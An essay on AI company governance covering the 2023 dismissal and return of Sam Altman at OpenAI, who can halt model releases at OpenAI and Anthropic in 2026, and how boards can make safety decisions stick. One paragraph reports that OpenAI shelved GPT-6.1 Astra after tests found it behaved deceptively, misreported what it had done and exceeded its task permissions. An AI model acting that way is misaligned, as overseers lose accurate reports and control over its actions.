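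That autumn Sutskever collected about seventy pages of internal messages to show that Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. He feared Altman and sent the material to other directors as disappearing messages, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a *New Yorker* investigation. Toner and McCauley thought the material confirmed what they already believed, according to a copy of the investigation on Readwise. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also told the board about problems with Altman's management, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

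On 17 November Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Sutskever and the three outsiders had made the decision. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work. It made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did.

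Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He says he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought it, but thezvi doubts this. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any staff who followed. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. They also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

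Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider, and on 21 November it agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

### What the directors said they hadn't been told

The board gave almost no examples at the time. In May 2024 Toner said the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to the matter. Staff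 had expected little of ChatGPT, which may partly explain why the board wasn't told about the launch, but doesn't explain Toner's other examples.

By then the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had acted within their authority but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. OpenAI did not publish the firm's findings in full, and *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, an online summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, claims that the firm never wrote a report and only briefed directors orally.

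Trust and safety are harder to separate than the review suggests. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, calls the contrast a red herring. Directors who can't believe what a chief executive tells them about safety checks can't judge whether a product is safe, even if they have no specific danger in mind.

Former OpenAI directors Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that the board had rushed Altman's dismissal because it was inexperienced. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors also testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk, but it wasn't deciding whether the board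 had been right to dismiss Altman. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, Toner repeated that the board had not received the information it needed. She called for companies to disclose how they make decisions and to let in independent auditors.

### Did the board lack power, or reasons?

On one reading, the board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision hold. Staff could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and investors could withhold money, leaving the board in control of a company with few employees and little funding. A better explanation for the dismissal would not, on this reading, have changed that.

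The other reading is that the board had real power and wasted it. It published one sentence of explanation and kept the evidence private. It chose an interim chief executive who turned against the decision within days, and it had not prepared any important partner to defend the decision.

Murati's part suggests that evidence alone would not have been enough. She had made serious complaints herself, and she still signed first, perhaps because she thought Altman's return would do less harm than the company's collapse. But most employees didn't know of the complaints, and the board gave them little reason to risk their jobs and shares for its decision. Better reasons might have won the board allies, and through them some of the power it lacked. The second reading is also more useful to other boards, since they can't stop employees from leaving but can prepare an explanation and a successor.

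### Who made OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI's safety committee now has the formal right to halt a release. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever done so, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). On 12 May 2026 he said under oath, in testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions and demands for more data had "many other times" ended up delaying a model.

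| Decision | What is known about who decided | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays, before May 2026 | The committee asked for them and met no pushback | Which models, when, for how long and why |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates | Whether the committee approved the release, added conditions or just didn't object |
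| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September 2026 | The head of safety systems explained it for the company | Who made the decision, and whether the committee had a part in it |

OpenAI took less than a month to clear Astra. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. Altman or his delegate presumably cleared it, since the final decision is theirs unless the committee intervenes, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

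OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and names no board or committee.

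Giving up a planned launch is good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, but it is little evidence of whether the directors could impose one. Kolter's delays are better evidence of that, though as far as outsiders know, management never seriously opposed them. The only publicly known case of an OpenAI board openly defying its chief executive is still the one from 2023.

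### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus doesn't clearly state who makes the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

Anthropic's safety framework is clearer. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

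This gives the trust something close to a veto in that one case, but the power comes from a company policy that Anthropic can rewrite, not from the trust's shares. The rule also applies only if somebody recognises that a report relies "heavily" on the argument. In other cases the directors could presumably overrule the chief executive, since they can dismiss him, and the trust could replace directors who failed to act. The founders could dissolve the trust if they had enough shareholder support.

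Outside shareholders will rarely be able to enforce the trust's terms. Anthropic has now filed the trust agreement publicly. Sharma reports that investors can sue under it only if they hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have separate rights to enforce it.

No public case shows Anthropic's board or trust stopping a release that management wanted. People outside the company cannot yet tell whether its arrangements work well.

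### Can mission guardians defeat their own aim?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that directors who can override investors to protect a mission may end up damaging it. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper that Gioino describes. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold Unilever shares.

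In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, including in the territories where the directors had wanted to end sales. It later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, but that figure exaggerates the directors' effect because investors also disliked Unilever's attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in January 2022.

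Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors in 2023 thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe company. He is still there, but most of them have left, as have prominent safety researchers. Two of the people closest to the crisis, Sutskever and Murati, later founded companies without such guardians. Fried also thinks OpenAI's present directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon.

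He prefers Anthropic's structure because investors can help end the trust, which gives the trustees a reason not to go too far. But trustees who back down whenever investors object strongly would also back down over a dangerous model if it were profitable enough. Investors also can't end the trust without the founders, who now seem to be the main threat to it.

Three companies are also a small sample. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had kept Altman and said nothing, and some of the researchers might have left anyway. The nonprofit also kept control long enough for two attorneys general to demand a safety committee with power over releases. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that their settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She still worries that directors who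 sit on both boards will find it hard to ignore the potential profits.

The Harvard argument is strongest against guardians who hold one drastic power and use it without preparation. Delaying a release by six weeks costs investors far less than dismissing a chief executive, and gives staff less reason to revolt. Boards that want to protect a mission probably do better to use their power to delay, and to use it early and often.

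### What makes a decision hold

A board that stops a release should publish its reasons the same day, or at least give them to all staff. Norvane's committee could write: "The filters don't read the model's memory. Our rules require a test of that route, and nobody has run one. We will vote again after an outside team has done the test." Employees may still be angry, but they can see what would end the delay. A dismissal is harder to explain because of privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, so the directors should agree with a lawyer beforehand on how much they can disclose.

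The lawyer who advises the board should work for the board. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), Toner says a company lawyer tried to pressure her during the 2023 crisis, which she considered an intimidation tactic. If directors rely on the company's lawyers, those lawyers may be advising the other side in a crisis.

Before dismissing a chief executive, the board also needs a successor who has seen the evidence, agrees with the decision and will keep defending it under pressure. OpenAI's board named two interim leaders in three days. If a board plans for succession before it has any dismissal in mind, it can include candidates from outside the company and review the plan annually without suggesting that anyone is about to leave.

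Allies take longer to find. The directors can't consult many people about a dismissal without the news leaking, but they can explain their release rules to large investors, major customers and senior researchers long before applying them. An investor who knew when buying shares that a release could be delayed by six weeks has less reason to treat a delay as a betrayal. OpenAI's committee also has potential allies in the two attorneys general, who secured its powers and meet the company's leaders regularly.

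The company must also be able to afford the decision. Sharma suggests having the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including its effect on cash, customers' contracts and pay, before the board approves a launch. At Norvane's rate of $40 million for six weeks, 90 days would cost about $86 million. If the company has only $60 million to spare, its directors have adopted a safeguard it can't fully afford, and they should find this out before a launch depends on it.

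Finally, everyone should know what happens if management ignores the board. Sharma wants companies to record, before the release, who authorised any override and why, and to set clear consequences for unauthorised overrides. A board could make executives' bonuses depend on following these rules. Companies that buy AI can ask for notice when a developer weakens a promised safeguard, and for the right to leave the contract if that happens.

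All of this depends on lasting records. The minutes should include the evidence the directors saw, the vote, the objections and the conditions for restarting. Sutskever's seventy pages may have justified the 2023 dismissal, but he sent them in a format designed to disappear, and the public still can't read them.
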